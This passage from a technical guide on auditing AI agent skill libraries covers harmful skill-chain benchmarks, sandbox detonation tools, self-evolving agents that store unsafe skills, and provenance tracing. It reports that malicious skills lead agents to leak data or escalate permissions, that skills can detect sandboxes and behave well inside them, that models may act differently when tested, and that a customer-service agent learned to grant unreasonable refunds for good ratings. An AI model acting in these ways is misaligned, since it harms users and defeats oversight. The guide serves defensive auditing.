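| GPT-5.5 | 1.6 → 48.1 | not tested | 2.9 → 10.2 → 17.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 → 30.0 | 5.5 → 97.8 | 10.0 → 30.1 → 35.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7 → 26.4 | not tested | 20.1 → 40.0 → 52.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3 → 25.5 | not tested | 10.5 → 8.9 → 17.4 |
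| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7 → 75.5 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 19.4 → 31.9 → 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 → 91.5 | not tested | 26.9 → 40.6 → 43.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | not tested | not tested | 47.3 → 81.9 → 88.4 |

In the capability-flow test, three models showed almost no effect and DeepSeek-V4 completed the harmful chain in more than nine trials out of ten, so the average of 33.6 per cent describes none of them well. Resistance to one mechanism is also weak evidence of resistance to another. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed a capability-flow chain under the ordinary task description but installed the harmful skill in every endorsed trial, and GPT-5.4 showed nearly the same contrast. An auditor therefore has to test the model the office uses, and test again whenever the office changes models.

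All the state changes happened in mock environments with simulated files, services, marketplaces and approval systems. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the variety of real skill collections and the policies that real products enforce while an agent runs. The rates show what models can do when someone has built a harmful path for them to find, but not how often agents in real use encounter one.

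### From one path to a whole library

Xie and colleagues also give a formula for how small risks add up. If a library has N possible paths of a given length, and r is their average risk, the chance that at least one causes harm is approximately

R = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With 30 skills and r = 0.0001, there are 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, so R = 1 − 0.9999⁸⁷⁰, or about 8 per cent. For the 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 ordered triples, R is about 91 per cent.

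The formula assumes that the 24,360 paths fail independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Real paths share skills and settings. In the office library, every path that ends in `upload` depends on the same default, so these paths tend to be safe together or unsafe together. If we know only the average risk, R could be anywhere from 0.01 per cent, if all paths failed on exactly the same occasions, to 8.7 per cent for the pairs or 100 per cent for the triples, if failures overlapped as little as possible.

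The triples have a further problem, because an agent takes very few paths in any one task. If it took exactly one path of three skills, the values of a for all 24,360 triples would add up to 1, and their average could not exceed about 0.00004. The average risk would then be lower than the assumed 0.0001 even if every path were certain to cause harm. Xie and colleagues say they use the formula without claiming that real failures are independent. The formula shows how quickly the number of paths grows with their length, but an auditor should not report its results as estimates.

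### SkillDetonate

Security analysts have long run suspicious programs in a sandbox to see what they do, a practice known as detonation. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) introduces SkillDetonate, which applies this practice to skills. An ordinary agent uses the skill in a sandbox while the tool monitors *system calls*, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

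To follow data through the language model, SkillDetonate uses invented markers:

1. The auditor lists sensitive files. When the skill asks for one, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the contents.
2. The model sees only the marker, so if the marker turns up in something the model writes later, that text must derive from the sensitive file.
3. When a program reads marked data, the tool also marks everything that the program writes afterwards. Compressing or encrypting the data does not remove the mark.
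4. If marked data goes to an address that is not on a list of trusted ones, the tool reports a leak.

A second rule reports any write outside permitted folders and any program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions while it runs, the tool passes them to the agent and monitors what happens next.

SkillDetonate caught 96.7 per cent of synthetic attacks and flagged 2 per cent of harmless skills. Without the markers, it caught 95.8 per cent of attacks but flagged 16 per cent of harmless skills. Following the data with markers therefore mostly reduced false alarms about skills that had a legitimate reason to read a sensitive file or use the network.

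SkillDetonate caught 87.3 per cent of 622 real malicious skills. The researchers started with 703 and kept those whose harmful effect they could reproduce in one Linux sandbox. If the other 81 counted as misses, the rate would be about 77 per cent. In most misses, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. In others, the skill needed a live server or an account that the sandbox lacked, or the run exceeded the 15-minute limit.

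The office's open link would be hard to find this way. System calls show a connection to the storage service but not the access setting that the service applies to the link. If the office trusts the service, as it probably does, the upload raises no alarm either. The sandbox also reports any file as missing unless it belongs to the skill's own folder or the list of sensitive files, so a skill that depends on an archive left by another skill would not find it. To test the five office skills together, an auditor would have to put them in one folder and check the link's permissions separately.

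### SkillSentry

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the before-and-after comparison. It describes a tool that runs each test four times, with and without the skill in each of two simulated environments. One environment contains only what the task needs. The other adds a decoy that the suspected behaviour would use, such as a fake password file. The tool removes every effect that also occurs without the skill, then checks whether the remaining effects happened in full, whether the skill's files explain them, and whether the advertised task requires them.

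In one of their cases, which resembles the open link, a skill called Mission Control advertises a read-only monitoring dashboard, but one of its setup scripts gives every user of the computer write access to a shared log folder. SkillSentry supplied such a folder and ran the setup with and without the skill. The permissions changed only when the skill was present.

SkillSentry detected 96.1 per cent of the harmful skills in one collection and 94.7 per cent in another, and it wrongly flagged 4.2 and 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones. On a sample from the first collection, checking each skill took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens.

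The most useful result for an auditor comes from tests with parts of the tool switched off. Running skills without first reading their code found only 8 and 4 per cent of the harmful skills in the two collections, while reading the code without running it found 80 and 84 per cent. Most rates in this experiment are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests samples of about 25 skills. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. A test run rarely triggers a hidden behaviour unless someone has read the code and set up the conditions for it.

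If SkillSentry cannot reach the behaviour under test, it returns "unresolved" instead of a clean result. An auditor should make the same distinction in any record of tests, for example by separating runs where the agent never called `upload` from runs where it called `upload` and the link was private.

SkillSentry tests one skill at a time. To apply its method to `collect` and `upload` together, an auditor could place marked, invented sales figures in the folder and make the four runs described earlier. If a copy of those figures appeared at an address that outsiders can open, it would be strong evidence of a joint effect.

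### OpenSkillRisk

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with skills already known to be risky. It uses 263 such skills, selected from 175,891 in public marketplaces. Of the 263, 139 are malicious and 124 are risky only in some contexts, for example when the skill does more than the user asked for. Each skill comes with a harmless request and a sandbox in which stand-ins replace all outside services, return fixed answers and record what the agent tried to do.

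The researchers tested 15 pairings of a model with a harness. The share of tasks in which the agent took an unsafe action ranged from 17.11 per cent for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to 52.85 per cent for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every agent received a prompt warning that skills might carry risks the user did not know about, so the rates could be higher without that warning.

Skills that were risky only in context led to unsafe actions in 35.6 per cent of tasks on average, and openly malicious skills in 22.0 per cent. Agents also took the unsafe action in 18.5 per cent of tasks that involved sending data out, compared with 50.0 per cent of those that involved expanding the skill's authority. Both findings are discouraging for cases like the open link, a change of access that suits some folders and not others.

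Noticing a risk did not always prevent the action. Gemini 3.1 Pro warned about the risk in 72.6 per cent of tasks and acted unsafely in 26.6 per cent. In 8.0 per cent of tasks, it acted after recognising the risk or warned only afterwards. Failure to notice was the larger problem, as the model acted without any sign of recognising the risk in 18.6 per cent of tasks.

The researchers also wrote a protective skill that tells the agent how to examine other skills. When agents could choose whether to load it, unsafe actions fell by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points in the four models tested. Loading it every time cut unsafe actions by 11 to 21 points, but the agents then wrongly obstructed 22.5 per cent of tasks with harmless skills, up from 1.9 per cent.

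These results suggest that a skill can run cleanly in a test and still cause harm in actual use, because a careful agent may decline a harmful step that a different agent would take. The test record should therefore name the model and harness as well as the skill.

### How many runs are enough

A path that causes harm only sometimes can easily pass one test. If the probability of harm is p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all show no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Claude Opus 4.6 made a forbidden change in 5 of 32 runs of Khurdi's approval task, or 15.6 per cent. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84 per cent of the time, and an auditor would need 18 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The true rate could be as low as 5.3 per cent, in which case the auditor would need about 55 runs.

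Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models. No pairing of a model with a task caused damage every time. In the 13 damaging pairings from his development tests, a single run would have looked clean 80 per cent of the time on average. In five pairings from models he held back for a later check, the figure was 57.5 per cent, though the sample was smaller than planned. He designed the tasks so that damage would be common but not certain, which limits what they show about ordinary work.

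Testing can find common failures, but ruling out very rare ones takes too many runs to be practical. By the same arithmetic, an auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs of a single path to show, with the same confidence, that its risk is below the one in 10,000 used earlier.

Repetition is useful where the model makes choices. Running the code of `share` 18 times on one folder with the same service settings would add little, and it would be better to use those runs on different folders and settings.

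### Which combinations to run

An auditor cannot run every combination of skills. SkillDetonate needs roughly two and a half minutes per run. At that rate, running each ordered pair of 30 skills once takes about a day and a half. Running each ordered triple once takes about six weeks, and running each triple 18 times takes more than two years.

Software testers have a partial answer in *covering arrays*, sets of tests that include every pair of values at least once without including every full combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which 9 of 34 valid tests cover all the pairs. For the office, suppose that the folder, the default access and the recipient can each take two values. There are eight combinations, and four runs cover every pair:

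| Run | Folder | Default access | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sales | open | colleague |
| 2 | sales | private | outsider |
| 3 | brochures | open | outsider |
| 4 | brochures | private | colleague |

The table omits the worst combination, an email to an outsider with an open link to the sales figures, because that combination needs three particular values at once and the table guarantees only that every pair of values appears. This resembles the rule with three preconditions, where every pair of capabilities passes but all three together fail.

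Static methods can help the auditor choose which runs to add to those in a covering array. The union check shows which pairs of skills could match a forbidden combination, and taint tracking shows which of those pairs pass data between them. SkillSentry's results suggest that this guidance helps far more than adding unguided runs. The auditor should still reserve some runs for pairs that the static methods cleared, because those methods miss connections in the model's context.

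A high coverage score can be misleading. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the number of tools used in tests divided by the number available. If each office skill counts as a tool, a single run of `weekly_report("sales")` scores 5 out of 5, although it tests only one folder, one setting and one order of calls. *AgentAssay* adds separate measures for paths, states, boundary values and models because tool coverage counts a trivial call as much as a demanding one.

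Installing a skill can also change what an agent does even if the agent never calls it, because the skill's name and description may influence the agent. *Skill Roulette* (2026) describes an experiment on this effect and another on whether an agent still calls each relevant skill when a single prompt combines four tasks. An auditor could compare a run that has `upload` with one that replaces it with an inactive skill with the same description. Any difference between the runs would then be more likely to come from what `upload` does than from its description.

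### Triggers that never occur in a test

Some effects occur only after an event that the test does not include. To catch the nightly backup, the auditor can move the sandbox's clock forward, let the scheduled jobs run and compare the states again. Other triggers include a folder above a certain size, an expired password, a service that returns an error, and a second user who opens the file. These conditions may be visible in the code, but those within an external service may appear only in that service's documentation, or nowhere.

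A malicious skill may also look for signs of a sandbox and behave well when it finds them. SkillDetonate points out that a skill can ask the agent to judge whether it is in a test. The paper recommends more varied and realistic environments, simulated outside services and repeated runs with differently worded requests, but notes that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour.

A language model could distort the results by itself if it recognises that it is being tested. Placeholder passwords, services that always give the same answer or a folder with only three files might reveal the test, and the model may then act more cautiously than it would in real use. An auditor can check for this by making the environment more realistic in steps and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes, or by comparing test runs with logs from real use. If the agent creates open links in one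 test run out of 50 but in one real run out of five, the test is missing something, and the auditor should give its clean results little weight until they find the reason for the difference.

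## Checking skills the agent wrote for itself

An agent that learns can add a skill at any time, so even a careful audit of its library goes out of date. An office can repeat the checks before the agent stores a skill, before it reuses the skill in a new setting, and after any change to a skill that other skills call. Voyager and SkillCraft check a skill only before storing it, and only for whether it works.

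### Why one success is weak evidence

An unreliable routine can succeed by luck. Suppose a routine works in a quarter of attempts, and the agent stores it if it succeeds at least once in four tries. If the attempts are independent, the agent stores it with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. If the routine had to succeed in all of three attempts, the probability would be 0.25³, or 1.6 per cent.

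Success can also depend on temporary conditions. `share` may have worked because the user happened to be logged in to the storage service, or because the folder was small that week. Repeating the run five minutes later wouldn't reveal either condition, because both would still hold. The tester has to start from a clean snapshot and vary the conditions.

An unwanted effect may be the reason a skill succeeds. Suppose the agent first sent a private link, which the recipient couldn't open without an account, and then sent an open link that anyone could use. A check that tests only whether the recipient can open the link would reject the private version and store the open one. Repeating the test would not help, because the open link would pass every time.

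*Your Agent May Misevolve* shows this happening with an agent's memory of past cases. A simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and could look up how users had rated its earlier answers. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

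The researchers found a similar problem in workflows, the arrangements of steps in which an agent calls its model. They used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, to improve a coding agent's results on programming exercises. The best workflow looked harmless because it only made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. But the refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the rate of harmful results rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The combining step favoured detailed answers. In one case, it rejected a harmless simulation that only printed text and chose code that contacted an attacker's server.

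Three attempts could have this effect if the last step always chose code over a refusal, because the workflow would then refuse only when all three attempts did. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, all three would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match with 5.6 per cent is only suggestive.

### What to check before storing a skill

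The simplest improvement is to test a skill on tasks that the agent did not learn it from. *VeriSkill* (2026) does this for skills used in program verification. It accepts a revised skill only if the success rate on separate validation tasks goes up.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, also check how new skills affect the rest of the library. In their system, a new skill stays hidden from the agent until it passes four checks:

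1. A fixed program checks that the skill has the required fields.
2. The agent attempts 14 separate tasks with and without the skill, and the skill fails if it lowers the success rate.
3. A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe advice.
4. The system builds a set of skills one at a time, each time adding the skill that most improves the results of the whole set. It stops when no remaining skill helps.

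The last check can catch skills that are harmless alone but give conflicting advice together. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, an agent that stored every new skill improved until the third round of learning and then lost most of its gain. An agent that used the four checks improved in all five rounds and reached 72 per cent, ten percentage points above the other agent's best round, with a library about a fifth of the size.

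These results measure task success, and only the third check tests for anything unsafe. An open link would not lower the success rate, so `share` could pass the second and fourth checks. The samples are also small. The system repeats the 14 tasks three times for each set it considers, so one more success in 42 runs can be enough to admit a skill.

An admission test for `share` should therefore include the before-and-after comparison of effects, run on a folder the agent has never shared. If the office wants to keep the open link for brochures, it can store the skill with a condition limiting its use to public material.

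The test also has to cover the route by which the agent saves its own skills. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that the security scanner in Hermes, an agent that learns as it works, blocked only one of 40 attacks through that route.

### Reusing a skill in a new setting

A skill that was safe for one task may be unsafe for the next. *Your Agent May Misevolve*, published in September 2025, tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write and store a tool. The second was similar but could involve a security risk. For example, the agent might first write a tool for unpacking archives, then have to unpack one containing a file named `../etc/passwd`. The two dots mean "one folder up", so a tool that doesn't check file names could write the file outside the chosen folder.

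The researchers tested eight then-current models and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the second task. On average, it judged 65.5 per cent of the runs unsafe. In 34.5 per cent of all runs, the stored tool was flawed. In another 31.0 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check. Inspecting only the tool would therefore miss almost half of the unsafe runs.

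The paper's introduction gives the unsafe rate as "over 76%", but this matches the rate for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight models, at 76.0 per cent. The average is a better summary. Each model had 25 cases, so the highest rate and the lowest, 56.0 per cent, differ by only five cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate and was also the judge, so it may have judged its own work leniently.

In a separate example, an agent wrote a privacy filter that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the filter left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient when combined with other information.

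The filter's code was the same both times, so comparing versions would not reveal the problem. The agent needed to check whether the filter suited the new data. *SkillHarness* (2026) gives each skill a boundary that defines when the agent may safely use it. The filter's boundary could be "customer contact lists only", and the boundary for `share` could be "folders that anyone may read". A task outside a skill's boundary would then require a new test or a person's decision.

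*Your Agent May Misevolve* proposes a two-stage check for stored tools. A program scans each new tool for flaws before the agent stores it, and a language model judges the tool again when the agent reuses it in a new context. The second stage could catch sound tools that the agent is about to use unsafely. The researchers did not test this proposal.

### What newer tests found

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 newer models. It again had 25 cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The rate of unsafe reuse averaged 43.3 per cent, ranging from 24 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

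This is lower than 65.5 per cent, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues counted a run only if the agent reused its stored tool and the result was unsafe, so they would not have counted a run in which the agent ignored the tool and wrote equally unsafe code. For the same reason, their initial rate of zero does not show that the agents were safe before they had learned any tools.

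The researchers also tried reminding agents that tools they had written themselves might be unsafe. Across the ten models they tested this way, the average rate of unsafe reuse fell from 43.2 to 35.2 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 56 to 16 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 40 per cent, and Kimi K2 worsened from 40 to 52 per cent. The increase for Kimi K2 is only three cases, so it may be due to chance.

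*Practice Makes Unsafe*, from August 2026, examines how stored skills affect a new session. Each of its 25 episodes contains nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in the new session. The test software erases everything except the skill library after each task, so earlier tasks can influence later ones only through the library. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a learning method, all with the same model. All 21 stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

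When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. An office whose staff make only honest requests is closer to the harmless-task condition. But the average may hide exceptions, because in a closer study of two combinations, the rate averaged 16.0 per cent before any malicious task. Each episode also centres on one harmful goal, such as sending secret settings to an outside server, so the results are limited evidence about subtler effects like an open link.

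The paper also introduces SafeEvolve, which checks skills before the agent stores them and again when it reuses them. Before storage, a program called the critic reads the skill and its *lineage*, a record of its origin, revisions, audits and results. The critic gives the skill a risk score and marks any unsafe passages. Another program may delete or narrow those passages but can't add text. If no repair lowers the risk, the original skill still enters the library, with the audit attached.

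When the agent reuses skills, SafeEvolve ranks them by usefulness and risk. After a harmful result, it adds one to the harm count of every skill the agent retrieved for the task, and it retires any skill whose count gets too high. In the office example, it would raise the harm counts of both `list_files` and `upload`, although only `upload` creates the link.

The researchers compared several controls on an agent called OpenClaw. Each row of the table covers 150 harmless tasks in new sessions.

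| Control | Harmful results | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls with usefulness signals only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |

SafeEvolve-UP accepts a repair only if the skill still does well on a small set of harmless tasks. SecureClaw audits the agent's setup and applies fixed security rules, while ClawKeeper adds safety skills, plugins and a separate monitor. SafeEvolve had six harmful results, SecureClaw seven and SafeEvolve-UP eight. These counts are too close to rank the three on safety, but SecureClaw completed a larger number of useful tasks than either version of SafeEvolve. The version that used only usefulness signals prevented most of the harm, so part of the benefit may come from keeping a tidier skill library.

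SafeEvolve was less safe when either of two parts was switched off, which supports checking skills at both moments. Without the program that deletes unsafe passages, harmful results rose from 4.0 to 7.3 per cent. Without skill retirement, the share of new tasks for which the agent retrieved an unsafe skill rose from 8.7 to 17.3 per cent.

### How faults build up in a library

A library of skills that once worked can deteriorate. Services change, the agent saves near-copies of old skills, and one skill starts to return results that another can't read. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) calls such faults *skill technical debt*, after the software term for shortcuts that make later work harder. If an agent works around a fault during one task without repairing the stored skill, the fault remains for the next task.

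SkillOps first gives each skill a contract that lists its preconditions, its operation, what it produces, a check on the result and its known failures. It then scores the skill from 0 to 1 on five measures:

- utility, U: how often recent tasks used it successfully;
- redundancy, R: how many near-duplicates it has;
- compatibility, C: how often its inputs and outputs fit those of connected skills;
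- failure risk, F: how often it fails;
- validation gap, G: 1 if nothing checks its result, and 0 otherwise.

With equal weights, the health score of a skill is

H = [U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)] / 5

and the library's score is the average over all its skills. Suppose every recent task used `share` successfully, it has no duplicates, its inputs and outputs fit, and a check confirms that the link works. Its score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1, the highest possible. None of the five measures registers who else can open the link.

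Depending on the problem, SkillOps merges duplicates, repairs or retires skills, adds missing checks, or inserts a converter between two skills that don't fit. It can also pass risk from one skill to another that uses its output:

new risk = (1 − α) × own risk + α × highest risk among the skills that supply it

With α = 0.5, a skill with a risk of 0.2 that receives data from one with a risk of 0.8 gets a new score of 0.5. The idea is sensible, but it barely changed task success, which was 79.5 per cent with this step and 79.0 per cent without it. Song and colleagues explain that the planner did not yet use the added checks when choosing skills.

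Researchers tested SkillOps on ALFWorld by comparing the agent's planned actions with a stored correct sequence. With a library of 200 skills, SkillOps's own agent succeeded in 79.5 per cent of tasks with library maintenance and 71.9 per cent without it. Seven other agents gained between 0 and 2.9 percentage points from the maintained library. All 200 skills came from SkillsBench's curated collection and the researchers had added no faults, so the maintenance had little to repair.

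The researchers also enlarged the library to 2,000 skills, partly by adding deliberately faulty copies. According to the paper's text, the share of degraded skills rose from 15 to 90 per cent, but its breakdown of the libraries shows no more than 50 per cent. As the library grew, the success rate fell from 43.4 to 35.9 per cent for an agent that searched by keywords and similarity, but only from 51.0 to 49.4 per cent for one that used a language model to choose skills. The success rate of SkillOps's agent stayed at about 80 per cent.

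SkillOps received structured details of each task that the other agents lacked, so its lead is not a fair measure of maintenance. In a separate test with 200 skills, an agent that chose skills with a language model also reached 79.5 per cent when given those details. The experiments give some support for maintaining a library, but they do not show how quickly faults accumulate in real use or whether maintenance reduces harmful effects.

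Merging duplicates can also introduce a fault. Suppose the office has two versions of `upload` that both take an archive and return a link, but one is for open links and the other is for private links. Under the paper's definition they are redundant, because their interfaces match. SkillOps's current program would keep both, because it merges only skills with identical text. Merging skills by interface alone might lose the private version.

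A faulty skill can also influence skills that never call it. If an agent has `share` in its context while it writes a skill for publishing minutes, it may make the new skill create open links too. Deleting `share` would not fix the new skill. When Shang and colleagues deleted the skills they had identified as the source of the decline, they recovered only 17 per cent of the lost performance.

Such contamination can sometimes be reversed, though they call it irreversible. An office could restore an earlier copy of the whole library, or remove the faulty skill and everything the agent derived from it. The second option requires a record of which skills were in the agent's context when it wrote each new one. Shang and colleagues note that existing libraries do not keep this record.

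### When a skill that others call changes

Switching `upload` to private links made the sales report safer but broke the skill that sends brochures to customers. Both effects are immediate if every caller automatically uses the latest version of `upload`.

*Version pinning* prevents such surprises. Each version of a skill gets a permanent number or a fingerprint computed from its contents, and each caller specifies the exact version it uses. `share` can stay on version 1 of `upload` while someone tests version 2. Pinning would also help against attacks like those in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, where criminals published copies of existing skills, waited for people to install them and then added code that stole passwords and keys.

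Pinning a skill's version delays repairs as well as mistakes. The sales report will keep creating open links until someone switches it to version 2 of `share`. If the office can't accept that risk, it should block version 1 and let its callers fail until someone has tested them with version 2. It could then keep two versions of `share`, one for private reports and one for public brochures.

A pin keeps a skill's contents from changing, but the office still has to repeat its tests when the model, the harness or the storage service's settings change.

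When a skill changes, every skill that calls it, directly or indirectly, needs a new test. For `upload`, the callers are `share`, `weekly_report` and the brochure skill. The auditor should also consider skills that share files or text with `upload`.

| Skill | Recheck after `upload` changes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `upload` | Yes | It may create different links or handle files differently |
| `share` | Yes | It calls `upload` |
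| `weekly_report` | Yes | It emails the link that `share` returns |
| Brochure skill | Yes | Its customers may need an open link |
| `collect` | Only if `upload` needs a different kind of archive | It supplies the archive |
| `list_files` | No | It neither calls `upload` nor exchanges data with it |
| Nightly backup | Only if `upload` changes files on disk | It copies new archives |
| Page-publishing skill | Only if the text returned with the link changes | The model may respond to that text by publishing the link |

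Testing should start with `upload`, then move to `share`, and then to `weekly_report` and the brochure skill. A fault in `upload` is easier to find before three other skills have used its result. The skills built on `upload` still need their own tests, because a private link that works correctly may be useless to a customer. For `weekly_report`, the tester should check that the sales team can open the link and that an outsider can't.

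*Your Agent May Misevolve* recommends logging every change an agent makes to itself, marking versions known to be safe, running safety tests before a change takes effect, and testing rollback to an earlier version. For the office, rollback means restoring `upload` together with the versions of its callers that worked with it. Rollback does not undo effects outside the library, so any open links the agent has already created must be dealt with separately.

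An old version should eventually leave the library. SkillOps retires a skill if agents rarely use it successfully and a duplicate exists. That rule would never remove a popular skill that creates open links, so harm has to be a reason for retirement too. SafeEvolve-UP first lowers a suspect skill's rank, then places it in a reversible quarantine, and retires it only if the evidence against it grows.

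Before retiring version 1 of `upload`, the office should move any remaining callers to another version and look for skills that copied its behaviour. It should also store version 1 somewhere the agent can't run it, since an auditor may need the code to explain an old log.

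## Following data and permissions while the agent works

If somebody finds the open link three weeks after the report went out, an auditor has to work back from the link to whatever created it. The agent may have made a dozen links that day, so a list of skill names and times won't settle the matter. Each entry in the provenance record needs:

- an identifier for the call, and the identifier of the call that made it;
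- the exact version of the skill;
- the inputs, and where each one came from;
- the permission that allowed the call;
- the change that followed.

The harness should create the identifiers and hand them down from call to call, because a language model asked to copy them may get one wrong. For one run of `weekly_report("sales")` and the nightly backup after it, the record could look like this:

| Call | Made by | Skill, version | Input and its origin | Permission | Change |
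|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | user | `weekly_report`, 3 | "sales", from the user | user's approval | none |
| c2 | c1 | `share`, 1 | sales folder, from c1 | passed on from c1 | none |
| c3 | c2 | `collect`, 2 | sales folder, from c2 | access to team folders | archive A on disk |
| c4 | c3 | `list_files`, 1 | sales folder, from c3 | access to team folders | none |
| c5 | c2 | `upload`, 1 | archive A, from c3 | agent's storage account | copy B at the service; link L, open to anyone by default |
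| c6 | c1 | email action | link L, from c5 | agent's mail account | message M to the sales team |
| n1 | scheduler | nightly backup, 4 | archive A, from c3 | backup account | copy D on the company server |

To trace the public link, the auditor starts at L and finds c5, which ran version 1 of `upload` and left the access setting to the storage service. The auditor then follows the "made by" column from c5 to c2, c1 and the user's approval, and the input column from c5 to archive A, c3 and the sales folder. The record shows how the link came about, but finding out which step made it public requires repeating the run with one step changed.

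To find what else came from the same data, an auditor has to read the records forward from the source. The sales folder led to archive A, which led to copy B, link L and copy D, and the link led to message M. An auditor who followed only the "made by" column from c1 would miss copy D, because the scheduler started that backup. If the link were closed and B deleted, the sales figures would still be on the company server in copy D.

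*PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes a working system that records both kinds of connection. The system builds on PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, and links each tool run to its inputs, its outputs and the model calls that informed it. Developers turn on recording by adding a line of code to each tool's function.

### Standard traces

Many companies already collect traces of their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation that includes its own identifier and its parent span's. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define and name the spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. A conversation identifier can link several traces, and Honeycomb, a company that sells tracing software, requires it on every span of an agent's session.

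These spans cover the first line of the list above well. No span type represents a changed file or permission, so the office would have to add the skill version, the data's origin and the resulting change as extra fields. Spans also exist only where someone has added code to create them. If `weekly_report` runs as ordinary code and only the harness creates spans, the trace shows one tool execution but does not show `upload`.

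OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including MCP support in 1.39 and a rule in 1.41 that the span's name must contain the tool's name. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry marks the agent conventions as "Development" and advises software that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to a newer version by default, so traces from two products may use different names for the same thing.

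### Recording in the operating system

The operating system handles every file and connection, whether or not they appear in the agent's own log. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that application-level traces can miss scripts an agent writes as it works and programs that keep running in the background. SkillDetonate recorded activity at the operating-system level in a sandbox, and the same recording can run on a live machine.

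Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, also tackle the delay between cause and effect. Their tool runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and requires no change to the agent:

1. It reads the traffic between the agent and its language model, just before encryption or just after decryption, and gives each new prompt a number.
2. The number passes from the agent's process to every process it starts.
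3. When a numbered process writes a file, the kernel monitor attaches the number to that file.
4. Any process that later opens or runs the file receives the number too, even if the agent has long since stopped.

For the nightly backup, the number would go from `weekly_report` to archive A and from there to the backup program. Bao and colleagues argue that an earlier tool, AgentSight, would lose such a trail for two reasons. It monitors only processes that descend from the agent, and it matches events by time.

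AgentLoupe gives each independent prompt a new number and stores a pointer to the old number. Otherwise, the numbers would spread until everything on the machine seemed to come from one prompt.

Bao and colleagues timed three tasks with Claude Code, averaging five runs of each:

| Task | Time without recording | Added by AgentSight | Added by AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 167.1 s | 4.5% | 4.5% |
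| Writing a program | 100.4 s | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.0 s | 1.7% | 7.7% |

That overhead is modest, but it is much less certain that AgentLoupe's coverage is complete. Bao and colleagues describe it as complete, but their evidence consists of two staged attacks, one that used a scheduled job and one that left instructions in a file for a later session. AgentLoupe traced both to their origin. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how often the tool draws a false connection or misses a real one.

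Like SkillDetonate, AgentLoupe would record the upload but not the access setting for link L. An auditor needs both AgentLoupe's record and the agent's trace, since neither contains the whole chain.

### Where logging stops

Logging an action does not stop it. By the time someone reads entry c6, the email is in the team's inboxes, and a stranger may already have downloaded the archive. Deleting the link prevents further downloads but does not remove copies already made.

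Records also end at the boundary of an outside service. AgentLoupe keeps its numbers in the memory of one machine, so copy B has none. To find out who opened the link, the office would need the storage service's access log, if the service keeps one and will share it. Storing the service's identifiers for the copy and the link in entry c5 would make it easier to match that log with the office's own later. The office also has to keep its entries long enough to do this, and the law may partly determine how long it keeps them.

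Preventing the link requires a decision before `upload` runs.

### Labels and a check before each action

Like static taint tracking, *information-flow control* labels data, but it follows the actual values in one run and checks their labels before each action.

Two kinds of label are common. A confidentiality label lists who may read an item. When the agent combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the sales folder, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the salary file, only Ben and Chloe may read a report that uses both. An integrity label marks data as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything made partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted.

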